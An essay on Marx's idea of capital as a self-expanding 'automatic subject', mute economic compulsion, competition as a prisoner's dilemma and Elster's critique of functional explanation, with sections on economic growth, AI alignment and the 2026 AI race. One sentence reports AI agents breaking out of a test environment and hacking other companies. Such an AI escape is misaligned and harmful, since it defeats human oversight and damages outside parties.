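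Marx concluded that "The circulation of capital has therefore no limits." He meant that no sum of money completes the circuit. He did not believe that capital could grow forever, as his ridicule of Richard Price shows. He took the contrast from Aristotle, who distinguished household management from the art of making money. A household needs only so many useful things to live well, which limits how much it should acquire. Money-making has no such limit, because its goal is money and there can always be more of it.

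Marx's argument that the merchant has as much reason to enlarge £110 as £100 holds only if, as he wrote, "the expansion of value is once aimed at". A merchant who trades in cotton only to buy a house by the sea will stop when he has it. The formula explains why someone who pursues gain for its own sake never reaches a natural end, but not why anyone would pursue gain in that way.

### How the aim becomes the owner's own

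In Marx's account, the capitalist adopts the purpose of the circuit he runs. A successful M–C–M′ circuit produces more money, whoever is in charge, and the capitalist makes this result his personal aim. Marx called him "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". Marx limited this description to the owner's business life, since an owner functions as a capitalist only in so far as ever more wealth is the sole motive of his operations. At home, he may be generous to his children and careless with money.

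Greed is not enough to make someone a capitalist, because misers are greedy too. Marx called the capitalist "a rational miser", who increases his money by repeatedly risking it in trade, while the miser tries to save it by keeping it out of trade. People can also fill the capitalist's role without being greedy. A manager hired by a retired merchant may care mainly about music, but he will still look for cotton to sell at a profit if that is how he keeps his job.

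Personification describes this role but doesn't explain how it comes to govern so much of the world's wealth. Compounding explains part of it. Suppose two merchants start with £100 each and both make 10 percent a round, but one spends his gains and the other reinvests them. After ten rounds, the second merchant owns 72 percent of their combined capital. Most of the money now belongs to the merchant who wants more of it, though neither has changed his mind or taken anything from the other. Competition adds to this effect because a merchant who doesn't expand may lose his trade to one who does.

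### What Marx meant by an "automatic subject"

In the same chapter Marx followed value as it changes from money into cotton and back into money, growing on the way. In the German text he wrote that value becomes an "automatisches Subjekt", or automatic subject. The standard older English translation obscures this by saying that value "assumes an automatically active character". The German then calls value the subject of a process, but in the English this is "the active factor".

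The literal translation, "automatic subject", can mislead too, since "automatic" now suggests a machine that does what somebody set it to do. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, argues that Marx meant something that can move itself, rather than something that responds mechanically to an outside push. An editor's bracketed note in *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals* (1928), a German printing of the first volume of *Capital*, likewise explains the phrase as a being with its own motion.

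The term "subject" comes from Hegel, for whom a subject develops through its own activity and remains itself as it changes. Hegel wrote that the truth must be grasped as both substance and subject, and Marx used both words for value on a single page. Bensch argues in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“* that Marx chose them deliberately and meant them neither as metaphor nor as irony. The merchant's money partly fits Hegel's description, since it turns into cotton and then into £110 while he records it in his accounts as the same capital throughout.

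Marx weakened the passage when he revised the French translation of 1872–75, which the Association Culturelle Joseph Jacquemotte's *Marx, à mesure* (2024) reprints. The French text drops the word "subject" and describes value as "an automatic substance, endowed with a life of its own". The German claim that value has acquired the occult power of adding value to itself becomes a claim that it only "seems" to have acquired it. Marx may have had second thoughts about the claim. He may also have wanted to spare his readers some German philosophy, since he told his publisher he was afraid the early chapters would put the French public off. A little later, though, the French text still describes value as a substance that moves itself.

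### Is capital really a subject?

Moishe Postone, a historian and social theorist, built much of *Time, Labor and Social Domination* (1993) on this passage. Lukács had seen the working class as the subject of history, the group that would come to understand society and remake it. Postone argued that capital is the subject, though not a conscious one. He meant that capitalist society moves in a direction of its own, which people produce through their work without choosing it, and which governs owners and workers alike.

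Nesbitt explains in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject* that Postone described this movement as a treadmill. Suppose spinners normally make ten pounds of yarn an hour, and one mill installs machines that let them make twenty. While most yarn still comes from the old machines, that mill earns an extra profit on every pound. Once all the mills have the new machines, twenty pounds an hour becomes normal. By Marx's reasoning about the power loom, those twenty pounds then have only the value that ten had before, so the extra profit disappears and the mills have to look for another improvement. Society has twice as much yarn, but the pressure to produce is just as strong as before.

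On this view, workers' struggles help keep the treadmill going. If spinners win shorter hours, for example, their employers have a reason to buy labor-saving machines. Postone therefore did not expect the working class to free itself by taking capital's place as the subject. He thought people would have to abolish that subject to become "the subjects of their own liberation".

The political theorist Werner Bonefeld is one of the critics who think this view attributes too much to capital. Jackson reports in *Lebowitz, Lukács and Postone* that Bonefeld objected in 2004 that Postone's theory of capital as subject is "affirmative", meaning that it accepts as a true description something Marx meant to criticize. Bonefeld had already discussed the relation between capital and labor in *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (1995), a reply to the theorist Bob Jessop. Two German writers,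 Jürgen Behre and Nadja Rakowitz, later drew on his arguments. According to Sommer and Wolf's reply to them, *Kapital kao "automatski subjekt" i jedinstvo prikaza i kritike*, Behre and Rakowitz hold that Marx explained the automatic subject as an inverted form and destroyed the idea by explaining it.

The relation between people and what they make is inverted here. If the spinners in a mill go on strike, the cotton stays in its bales and the machines stand still. The owner's £1,000 does not become £1,100, and the money cannot restart the work. The spinners will probably return, but only because they need the job. Describing this as the movement of capital leaves out the people who do the work and the class relation that brings them back to it.

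Hudis (2005), in *The Death of the Death of the Subject*, adds an argument based on the order of Marx's book. Marx speaks of an automatic subject while he is discussing only buying and selling, where money seems to grow unaided. In the next chapter, he argues that exchange by itself cannot create a surplus, because a merchant who overcharges a customer by £10 gains only what the customer loses. He then turns to production and finds that capital depends on living workers. Hudis concludes that capital no longer appears to be a self-moving subject once Marx considers production. He also points out that Marx removed all three references to value as a subject from the French edition.

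Hudis is right that value cannot grow by itself, but what makes capital grow is a separate question from what direction it takes. The spinners in the mill make the yarn, but the owner still judges the year by whether £1,000 has become £1,100. Micaloni even treats production as the place where capital comes closest to being a subject, because there it gradually takes over decisions that workers used to make. For instance, a machine comes to set the pace that the spinner once set herself.

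The critics have a stronger case when they turn to history. Jackson cites Marx's chapter on the working day, in which workers' campaigns and factory inspectors' reports lead to a legal limit on factory hours. People acting together changed the terms on which every mill owner sought profit. Postone could answer that the owners kept seeking profit and bought faster machines. Both can be true, since a law can restrict how people pursue a goal without changing the goal. The factory laws therefore don't show whether such struggles could ever end the circuit, which is what Postone and his critics disagree about.

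### Capital and a maximizing program

The circuit resembles a computer program that maximizes a quantity. Suppose an online shop uses a program to set its prices. The programmers give it an objective, a formula that scores results by profit. The program tries a price, gets feedback from the day's sales, and stores what it has learned for the next day. In M–C–M′, an increase in money corresponds to the objective, profits and losses to the feedback, and the account books to the memory.

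When merchants reinvest their profits, each trade's share of capital also comes to reflect its past returns. Suppose a cotton merchant and a linen merchant each start with £100 and reinvest everything, with cotton earning 10 percent a round and linen 5 percent. After ten rounds they have about £259 and £163, so cotton's share of their combined capital has grown from half to 61 percent, even though nobody compared the two trades or decided to favor cotton. Computer scientists use a similar rule in a family of learning methods called multiplicative weights. The program multiplies each option's weight by a factor that depends on how well that option has just done.

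But the programmers can find the shop's objective in the code and change it, and capital has no such place. Each merchant keeps his own accounts, and none of them tries to maximize the total. A firm may even profit by ruining a rival when the two would have earned more between them if both had survived. Many owners who each try to enlarge their own capital therefore do not add up to a single program that maximizes capital as a whole. It is also harder to change what they aim at. If one merchant decides to run his business for the benefit of his town, the aim has changed for his £259 and for nothing else. (Whether an objective scattered in this way could amount to something that capital wants is a further question.)

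AI models fall in between. Developers can inspect and change the reward they use in training, but any goals a model acquires from that training would be spread through its internal connections, where nobody can simply look them up.

### An economy aimed at growth

If the economy has an objective, AI companies may pass it on to the systems they build. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that this is likely. AI researchers use "alignment problem" for the difficulty of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. O'Neill and his colleagues think the economy has the same problem, because it pursues endless growth instead of human wellbeing within the planet's limits. They compare the danger to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only objective is to make paperclips, and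 which turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. They fear that an extremely capable AI that had learned to pursue growth might likewise treat people as resources for its own expansion.

They would replace maximizing with "satisficing", which they define as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single aim to the extreme. A surplus in one area cannot make up for a shortfall in another. They take the thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring represents basic needs such as health and education and whose outer ring represents environmental limits. Marx's farmer satisfices in a small way, since he stops trading when he has the clothes he needs.

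O'Neill and his colleagues also want caps on resources, such as the energy that data centers use. They think greater efficiency is not enough, because a factory that saves energy usually goes on to produce more. The merchant who reinvests would do the same, because any money he saves becomes part of the M he starts his next round with. They propose turning the leading AI companies into nonprofits under collective ownership and favoring AI tools over AI agents.

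The weak point in their argument is the step from the economy's objective to the AI's. They write that developers in a growth economy "would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". But a company that wants to grow may train a model to diagnose illnesses and reward it for correct diagnoses, and that training need not refer to growth. The profit motive is more likely to affect how carefully the company tests the model and how soon it sells it. O'Neill and his colleagues also make this argument, which does not require the AI to share the company's aims.

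They also move too easily from capital to growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output. The merchant wants his own £110, and he can get it in a year when GDP falls. Conversely, the Soviet Union pursued growth in output for decades with hardly any private capitalists. A government that dropped GDP as a target would therefore leave M–C–M′ unchanged. A cap on energy would have more effect, because it would bind companies whatever their owners wanted, much as the legal limit on factory hours did.

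## How competition compels workers and owners without anyone in command

Owners who would like to chase profit less hard often say that their rivals won't let them, and Marx took this excuse seriously. In the chapter of *Capital* on the working day, he wrote that the overwork of laborers does not depend on the individual capitalist's good or ill will, because free competition confronts each capitalist with "external coercive laws". He thought workers faced similar pressure, which he called the mute compulsion of economic relations. The Danish philosopher Søren Mau has developed a theory of power from that phrase.

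### Mute compulsion

In *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, Mau (2021) argues that theories of power usually recognize only violence and ideology. Violence works on people's bodies through pain or the threat of it, while ideology works on their minds by shaping what they take to be just, natural or unavoidable. Mau adds economic power, which works on their surroundings. If people can get what they need to live only by acting in a certain way, most of them will do so, and nobody has to threaten or persuade them. A spinner may think the mill's hours are unjust and may never have faced violence, but she will still go to work because she has no other way to buy food.

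Spectre's *Abstract Models, Concrete Frictions* (2024), a review of Mau's book on the subject, traces the idea to Joseph Townsend, a clergyman whose remarks Marx repeatedly copied into his notebooks. Townsend recommended hunger as a way to make the poor work because he thought it was a "peaceable, silent, unremitting pressure", while forcing them by law caused "trouble, violence and noise".

Mau thinks mute compulsion still depends on force. It differs from violence day to day, since nobody has to use force to make the spinner turn up at the mill, but it would not last long without the courts and police who protect property. If she tried to grow food on the mill owner's land, the police would remove her, which is partly why hunger drives her to the mill.

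Mau distinguishes a vertical and a horizontal part. The vertical part is the relation between owners and people who have to sell their labor-power to live. A medieval peasant had land and tools, so a lord who wanted a share of the crop had to be able to take it by force. A mill owner only has to refuse a spinner a job. She can leave his mill and look for another, but, as Marx noted, she cannot leave the whole class of employers and still eat. Mau adds that this holds only if the people she might turn to are in the same position. A brother with a farm, for example, could feed her through a long strike.

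The horizontal part is the relation between sellers of the same thing. Mills compete for customers, and spinners compete for jobs. In 1848, Leonard Horner, a factory inspector in Lancashire, had workers questioned about their hours. About 70 percent wanted a ten-hour day. Most of the men who were working longer said they would prefer ten hours even for less pay, but that if they refused the longer hours, unemployed men would get their places. The long hours were therefore poor evidence of the men's wishes, although some manufacturers had presented them as proof that workers wanted them.

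Workers can depend on an owner who faces no competition. If one firm owned every mill, the spinners would still need its jobs, but no rival would put pressure on the owner. Mau argues, however, that market competition governs a whole society only where most people have to work for wages.

### Two mills and twenty-six potteries

Suppose two mills sell the same yarn. If both run ten hours a day, each earns a profit of 10. If one runs twelve hours while the other stays at ten, the longer-running mill takes some of the other's customers and earns 14, while the other earns 4. If both run twelve hours, the extra yarn lowers the price and each earns 8.

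Each owner can work out what to do without knowing his rival's plans. Running twelve hours instead of ten raises his earnings from 10 to 14 if the rival runs ten, and from 4 to 8 if the rival runs twelve. So both run twelve hours and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had run ten, and their spinners work two more hours a day. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

How far competition compels an owner to run twelve hours depends on how much he can afford to lose. If he stays at ten, he still makes 4, and with no debts he may be able to live on that. If he owes 5 in interest, he will eventually lose the mill.

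The owners might promise each other to stop at ten hours. An owner who breaks the promise gains 4 in the first year, but if his rival then switches to twelve hours for good, he loses 2 every year after that, and the gain is gone after two such years. The promise may hold between two owners who watch each other closely and expect to be in business for decades. It is less likely to hold among fifty owners, or where an owner thinks his rival won't survive a year on 4.

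A law can hold owners to a ten-hour day where a promise fails, because a fine changes their profits. Suppose the fine for running twelve hours is 5. Against a ten-hour rival, an owner then earns 9 by running twelve hours and 10 by running ten. Against a twelve-hour rival, he earns 3 by running twelve and 4 by running ten. Ten hours is now more profitable whatever the rival does. But if inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 40 to have the same effect. Parliament passed five labor laws between 1802 and 1833 without voting any money for officials to enforce them, and according to Marx they remained a dead letter.

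In 1863, Josiah Wedgwood & Sons and 25 other firms with large potteries in Staffordshire petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They said they deplored the evils of the trade, but "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" among manufacturers. Parliament brought potteries under the Factory Acts the next year.

Marx also described a case in which owners did reach an agreement. When cotton became expensive, manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten their mills' hours until about the end of November 1871. The wealthier manufacturers, who both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to contribute money.

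An employer has an obvious motive to blame his rivals, so his willingness to accept a law is better evidence that competition compels him than his regrets are. Even that willingness is not conclusive, since the 26 pottery firms may have expected a law to hurt smaller potteries more. Some owners were unwilling. When a government commission asked about ending night work for boys under 18, the steelmaker E. F. Sanderson objected that men would cost more and that the manufacturers would probably have to bear the expense. A legal ban would have bound his English rivals too. Foreign steelmakers might still have undersold him, but he was also defending his own profit.

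### Does power need an agent?

Nobody ordered the potters to employ children for such long hours, and neither mill owner commands the other. Whether competitive pressure counts as power depends partly on whether power has to belong to someone.

Republican political theorists, who understand freedom as having no master, usually think that domination requires an agent who dominates. The best known of them, Philip Pettit, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. Even a kind master therefore dominates his slave. Pettit held that the dominating party must be an agent, such as a person or a company, not a system. On this view, an overseer who can dismiss a spinner for a cross word may dominate her, but the price of yarn cannot. At most, a low price leaves her more exposed to people like the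 overseer.

In *Exploitation as Domination* (2022), Nicholas Vrousalis argues that capitalists dominate workers because ownership gives them control over other people's labor. The domination is structural because it also depends on third parties, whom he calls regulators. For the spinner, these might include the court that enforces the owner's title and the bank that lends to him but not to her. They help maintain his power over her, whether or not they intend to. This explains the vertical part of mute compulsion without any mysterious force, but it explains less of the horizontal part, since neither mill owner controls the other's labor.

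Mau's definition is much wider. He defines power as the ability to make people do certain things, and says that capital has it as well as capitalists. He calls this power impersonal for several reasons. It belongs to a way of organizing society, and workers are not tied to any particular employer. In some cases, such as a fall in prices, nobody in particular exercises it. It also acts on people's surroundings instead of addressing them directly. Yet in *On the Economic Power of Capital*, a 2023 interview in Spectre, Mau denies that capital has agency. He calls capital an emergent property of relations among human beings, who do have agency.

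So wide a definition would also cover a drought, which can make farmers sell their cattle and leave, though no one would say that it rules them. Mau can answer that competition, unlike a drought, consists of what people do to one another, so a law can stop two mills from running twelve hours. This seems to be the difference that matters. People could remove the pressure on the mill owners together, though none of them can remove it alone. "Impersonal domination" is a reasonable name for this pressure, as long as the term isn't taken to mean that some person dominates.

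The economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that people have to submit to market forces nobody controls, but he thought this made them freer. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he defined coercion as one person controlling another's circumstances so that the other has to serve the first person's ends instead of following his own plans. By this definition, an employer does not coerce someone who takes an unpleasant job to avoid hunger, even though that person is in a bad position. Hayek made an exception for a monopolist of something vital, such as the owner of the only spring in an oasis.

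Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the alternative to the impersonal forces of the market is the arbitrary power of other people. If the price of linen doesn't determine which weavers have to leave the trade, an official will, and the weavers will have to please that official. Hayek thought it better for them to depend on market prices, which aren't set by anyone's opinion of them.

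Hayek and Marx agree that a worker can leave any one employer, but Hayek sees this as her protection and Marx as an illusion of freedom. Both views have some truth. In a town with twenty mills, a spinner can leave a bullying overseer, whereas a serf could not leave a bullying lord. But she cannot escape a demand that all the mills make. If competition has brought them all to a twelve-hour day, she cannot get a ten-hour day by changing mills.

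Hayek's argument has considerable force against Mau, who says in the interview that ending capitalism requires abolishing the market. Someone would then have to decide who makes what. But the argument has almost no force against the potters, because they asked for a general rule that would leave every firm free to compete, and Hayek himself wrote that legal limits on working hours are compatible with competition.

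### The race among AI developers

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies described their employers' position much as the potters had described their own. In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", they warned that AI's capabilities may soon outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

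The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but doesn't ask for the slowdown itself. The potters' request was easier because Parliament could bind every pottery in the country, whereas no legislature can bind AI companies in both the United States and China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury argument that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A government that argues this way is reasoning like the mill owner who expects his rival to run twelve hours.

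Anthropic has partly tested what one company can do alone. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's head, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

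The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

Another of Lifland's estimates suggests that a single company can make some difference. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model for research on making models more capable. Lifland expects that if the company kept this up while AI took over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The two-week wait would have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it repeats with every model and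 affects the research itself. The first estimate is therefore small partly because of what Anthropic chose to delay. Both estimates come from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty.

### What the founders still decide

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that competition determines the outcome. Replying to Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September, he wrote that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Going public is not decisive evidence of this, because raising money is part of competing. Still, a company ahead of its rivals resembles the mill owner without debts, who can keep to ten hours and live on less.

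Companies have stopped when they thought they had to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its own training. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The pause and the promise would make no sense if competition left these companies no choice.

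Some reasons for staying in the race are also judgments rather than pressures. In a LessWrong discussion, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader gave a numerical example. If a company thinks things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, it will expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. That can be correct, but it depends on the company's opinion of itself, and every company in the race can hold the same opinion. They would then all continue, each convinced that it was reducing the danger. A company that argues this way has to defend its estimate, unlike a mill owner, who can point to his accounts to explain why he runs his mill twelve hours a day.

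Amodei also thinks that competition can push companies toward safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the mill example, this would work only if enough profit moved with the workers. Suppose good spinners leave a twelve-hour mill for a ten-hour one and take 5 of profit with them, so that each mill earns 9 when their hours differ. An owner whose rival runs twelve hours then earns 9 by running ten and 8 by running twelve. If the rival runs ten hours, the owner earns 10 by running ten and 9 by running twelve. Both owners therefore choose ten hours without any law. If the spinners took only 3 with them, both would go back to twelve. Amodei's recruits show that some such effect exists, but not that it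 is large enough, and he concedes that the race to the bottom is very real.

Karpf wants outside enforcement. In September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that evaluators without such backing would come to depend on the companies they watched. He also thought that Amodei's proposals all favored Anthropic, and one might have suspected Wedgwood of similar self-interest.

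In the November essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by calling for a law that would make such evaluators compulsory and let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, so he passes the test that Sanderson failed, at least on paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him as writing that companies should answer for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with every regulation. That demand would make little sense if competition left companies no room to take more care.

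## Whether capital can want anything

Limits on working hours can benefit the mills they restrain, and Marx sometimes wrote as if capital had obtained them for that reason. In the chapter of *Capital* on the working day, he compared Britain's Factory Acts to guano, the seabird droppings that English farmers spread on exhausted fields. He argued that greed had worn out the soil in one case and the workers in the other, and that the "same necessity" led to both remedies. But farmers bought guano because they wanted a crop the next year, whereas a mill owner could replace a worn-out spinner with someone from the countryside, and most owners opposed the laws. If capital got a healthy workforce because it needed one, it must somehow have pursued an aim that most capitalists did not have.

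The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thought that reasoning of this kind had done Marxism lasting damage. He argued this in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) and at greater length in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985). Nielsen (1993), in *What is Alive and What is Dead in Marx and Marxism*, reports Elster's complaint that capital sometimes appears in Marx with a mysterious will of its own, and that the factory laws meet its needs as if by magic. Elster admired much else in Marx. Like G. A. Cohen, he was an analytical Marxist. This group restated Marx's ideas with the tools of modern philosophy and economics and dropped the parts they judged unsound.

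### Explaining capital by what people do

Elster started from methodological individualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* describes as the claim that we must explain social phenomena by showing how they result from individual actions, and explain those actions by the intentions and other mental states behind them. For example, an individualist would trace the linen weaver's ruin to farming families who needed money and did not want to harm her.

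Individualists therefore accept that actions can have unintended results. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, published in the London Review of Books, Elster praised Marx's skill at tracing them. For example, every employer wants low wages for his own workers and high wages for everyone else's, because other employers' workers are his customers. If all employers cut wages, they all lose sales.

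Elster rejected explaining people's actions by the needs of capital. His example, in a chapter of Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986), was labor-saving machinery. When wages rise, labor-saving inventions help employers as a class by reducing the demand for workers, which holds wages down. Some Marxists took this benefit to explain why such inventions appear. Elster replied that capital is not an actor "with eyes that see and hands that move". A single firm has almost no effect on the general level of wages, and its rivals would share any benefit.

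Even the firm's own wage bill does not explain the pattern. The economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out that a firm has no reason to prefer new techniques that save labor, since a pound saved on machinery is worth as much as a pound saved on wages. Elster mentioned another economist Paul David's suggestion that the cause might be that higher wages lead firms to use more of the existing kinds of machines, and improvement happens to go faster where there are more machines. No one would then have chosen the outcome, even though it is the one capital would choose if it could.

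### Five conditions and the Factory Acts

A functional explanation explains a thing by its beneficial effects. Biologists, for instance, explain the heart by its usefulness in pumping blood. Elster accepted this in biology because natural selection connects the benefit to the organ. For a social practice, he held that a benefit to some group explains the practice only if:

1. the practice really has that effect;
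2. the effect is good for the group;
3. the people who carry on the practice do not intend the effect;
4. the group does not recognize that the practice produces it;
5. the effect keeps the practice going, through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

The conditions about intention and recognition exclude explanations based on people's ordinary purposes. If owners campaigned for a law because they foresaw its benefits, their foresight explains the law. The feedback loop matters most, because without it the benefit may be a coincidence.

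In the case of the Factory Acts, the practice is the legal limit on hours, the group is the mill owners, and the effect is a workforce healthy enough to keep the mills staffed. Marx believed the laws had this effect and described the "physical and moral regeneration" of factory workers in the 1850s, though real wages were rising in the same years and better food may explain some of the improvement. The effect probably benefited the owners too. Marx noted that the regulated industries flourished from 1853 to 1860.

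Few of the people behind the Ten Hours Act of 1847, which limited the hours of women and young people in textile mills, seem to have intended to preserve a workforce for the owners. On Marx's account, workers wanted a shorter day for themselves. Tory landowners supported them to take revenge on the manufacturers, who had just won the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain expensive. Most manufacturers fought the bill, so they presumably saw no benefit in it for themselves. The 26 pottery firms are different because they asked for a law. Their intentions help to explain it, and capital's needs add nothing to that explanation.

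The explanation of the 1847 Act fails at the feedback loop, because healthier workers in the 1850s could not have caused a vote in 1847. Elster pointed out that functional explanations apply to patterns that persist, not to single events, so it would be fairer to ask why the Acts lasted and spread. Marx's account does contain a feedback loop for this, in which owners saw the regulated mills prosper and soon boasted of the contrast with unregulated trades. But this loop works only because the owners recognized the benefit, and Elster's conditions rule out such recognition. The loop therefore explains the Acts' survival by what the owners had come to want.

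Elster's criticism applies to Marx's remark about necessity more than to the chapter as a whole. In the sentence about guano, Marx also mentions a workers' movement "that daily grew more threatening", and he later calls the normal working day the product of a "protracted civil war" between capitalists and workers. Both passages describe a struggle between people who want different things, which is the kind of explanation Elster asked for.

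### Short-term losses and long-term gains

Marxists could reply that the Acts hurt capital for a time in order to save it. Elster thought this reply made the theory impossible to refute. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1984), he summed it up as "heads I win, tails you lose", because even when the state acts against capitalists, the theory can say that this will serve capital later.

In his 1982 article, he distinguished the interests that a Marxist could appeal to. A Marxist could say that rejecting the Ten Hours Act would have served individual owners, who wanted to run their mills as long as they liked, and that passing it served the owners as a class by preserving their workforce. If the Act had hurt the whole class, a Marxist could still say it served "Capital" by making the system look fair. Marx similarly argued that English industrialists benefited from leaving government largely to the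 landed aristocracy, because workers then had to divide their energy between two enemies.

This is a good objection to a bad habit, but a careful Marxist could avoid the habit by stating in advance what benefit the Acts should bring and how soon, such as fewer days lost to sickness within ten years. If the number of days lost had not fallen by then, her claim would be false.

Elster also argued that the appeal to the long term contradicts the idea of a feedback loop. Suppose the Acts survive only because of how they affect owners. If they cost the owners money for ten years before paying off, the losses should get them repealed before any gains appear. A loop can respond only to what has already happened, so keeping the Acts through the losses would take someone who foresees the gains. The long-term story therefore needs a planner, and Elster thought that without evidence of one it amounts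 to a conspiracy theory.

He overstated this slightly. Squirrels store nuts in autumn and eat them in winter, and natural selection produced that behavior without foresight. This was possible because countless earlier squirrels had already gone through both the sacrifice and the benefit, and those that stored food left more young. Britain's one Parliament had passed only a handful of factory laws, too few for selection to work in this way.

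Elster suggested a simpler explanation for why governments protect business. A government has its own aims, such as winning wars or elections, and these cost money. It therefore needs a productive economy and will look after investors in its own interest. He wrote that calling it capital's servant for this reason is like calling the goose that lays golden eggs the master of the farmer who feeds it. Governments could have similar reasons to protect workers' health. Marx noticed that Germany and France had been lowering the height they required of army recruits, and a government that wants tall soldiers has a reason to limit factory hours.

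### Knowing why before knowing how

Cohen believed that Marx's theory of history requires functional explanation. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), and in a 1982 reply to Elster, he argued that we can know that a benefit explains something before we know how. For example, someone who knew nothing of natural selection could have been right that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed.

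Explaining something by its effects requires what Cohen called a consequence law. An ordinary causal law states that whenever A happens, B follows. A consequence law states that whenever A *would* lead to B, A happens. Elster illustrated it with social mobility. Suppose that talented poor people rise wherever their rise would make society richer. We could then explain their rise by its effect on prosperity, even if we didn't know how it came about.

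Researchers can test such a law by comparing cases. The mechanism behind it might be purposive, where somebody notices the benefit and acts on it, or Darwinian, where beneficial variants outlast the others. Cohen also allowed for other kinds, including self-deception, where people come to believe what it suits them to believe. He admitted that Marxists had not yet worked out such mechanisms well.

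In his chapter in Roemer's collection, Elster conceded of Cohen's proposal that "on the level of principle it is hard to fault it". His remaining objections were mostly practical. On the theory Cohen was defending, capitalism arose out of feudalism only once, and nobody can establish a law from one instance. Elster also thought researchers would learn more by looking for the mechanism than by collecting more cases.

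He also warned that a consequence law can hold even when the benefit explains nothing. His example came from the historian Paul Veyne's work on the ancient world, where many subjects accepted their rulers' power. Their acceptance was useful to the rulers and appeared just where it was useful, in very unequal societies. But extreme inequality could produce both the acceptance and its usefulness, because it led subjects to make peace with a position they saw no way to change and gave the rulers something to fear.

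The same problem arises with factory laws. Large mills exhaust their workers but also gather them in towns where they can organize. Laws would therefore tend to appear where industry most needed them, even if governments acted only under pressure from organized workers. The timing suggests that this pressure produced the laws. Marx wrote that France got a twelve-hour law only through the revolution of February 1848, and French workers can hardly have been much healthier the year before. In Britain too, the need existed for decades before any effective law did. A supporter of the consequence law would have to explain these delays.

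Several philosophers think Elster still asked for too much. Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, agree that it is worth finding out how individuals bring about large-scale events, but deny that this can replace explanations at the larger scale. One reason is that very different facts about individuals can add up to the same social fact. One mill goes bankrupt because its owner drinks, another because its owner misjudged the price of cotton. Both fit the rule that mills close when they cannot pay their debts, which a historian who knew only the owners' life stories might miss.

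Others agree with Elster that a functional explanation needs a mechanism. The political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Explaining Technical Change* (London Review of Books), called a functional explanation without its causal loop "a promissory note drawn on a causal account". Philip Pettit's *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000) makes the more modest claim that a benefit may explain why a practice is hard to dislodge, even if it explains neither how the practice began nor why it has lasted so far. If Parliament had tried to repeal the Ten Hours Act in the 1860s, owners who had come to value it might well have defended it. Their benefit made the Act more secure even in years when nobody attacked it. That seems right, but it is again the owners who would have acted.

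### Selection among firms

Competition between firms is the best candidate for a mechanism that gives capital a direction without anyone intending it. Elster himself had no objection in 1982 to explaining market behavior this way. The economist Armen Alchian had worked out the idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, as if their drivers had known where to go. Alchian argued that economists can likewise predict which kinds of firm will be common without assuming that anyone in them knows how to make a profit.

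Suppose 100 mills each have £1,000 of capital and make a profit of 10 percent a year. Ninety owners spend their profits. The other ten belong to a church that disapproves of luxury, so they live on a fifth of theirs and put the rest back into their mills, which grow by 8 percent a year. At the start, the trade reinvests 8 percent of its profits. After thirty years, each churchgoer's mill has about £10,000 of capital, the ten together own more than half the capital in the trade, and the trade reinvests 42 percent of its profits. After sixty years, it reinvests 73 percent.

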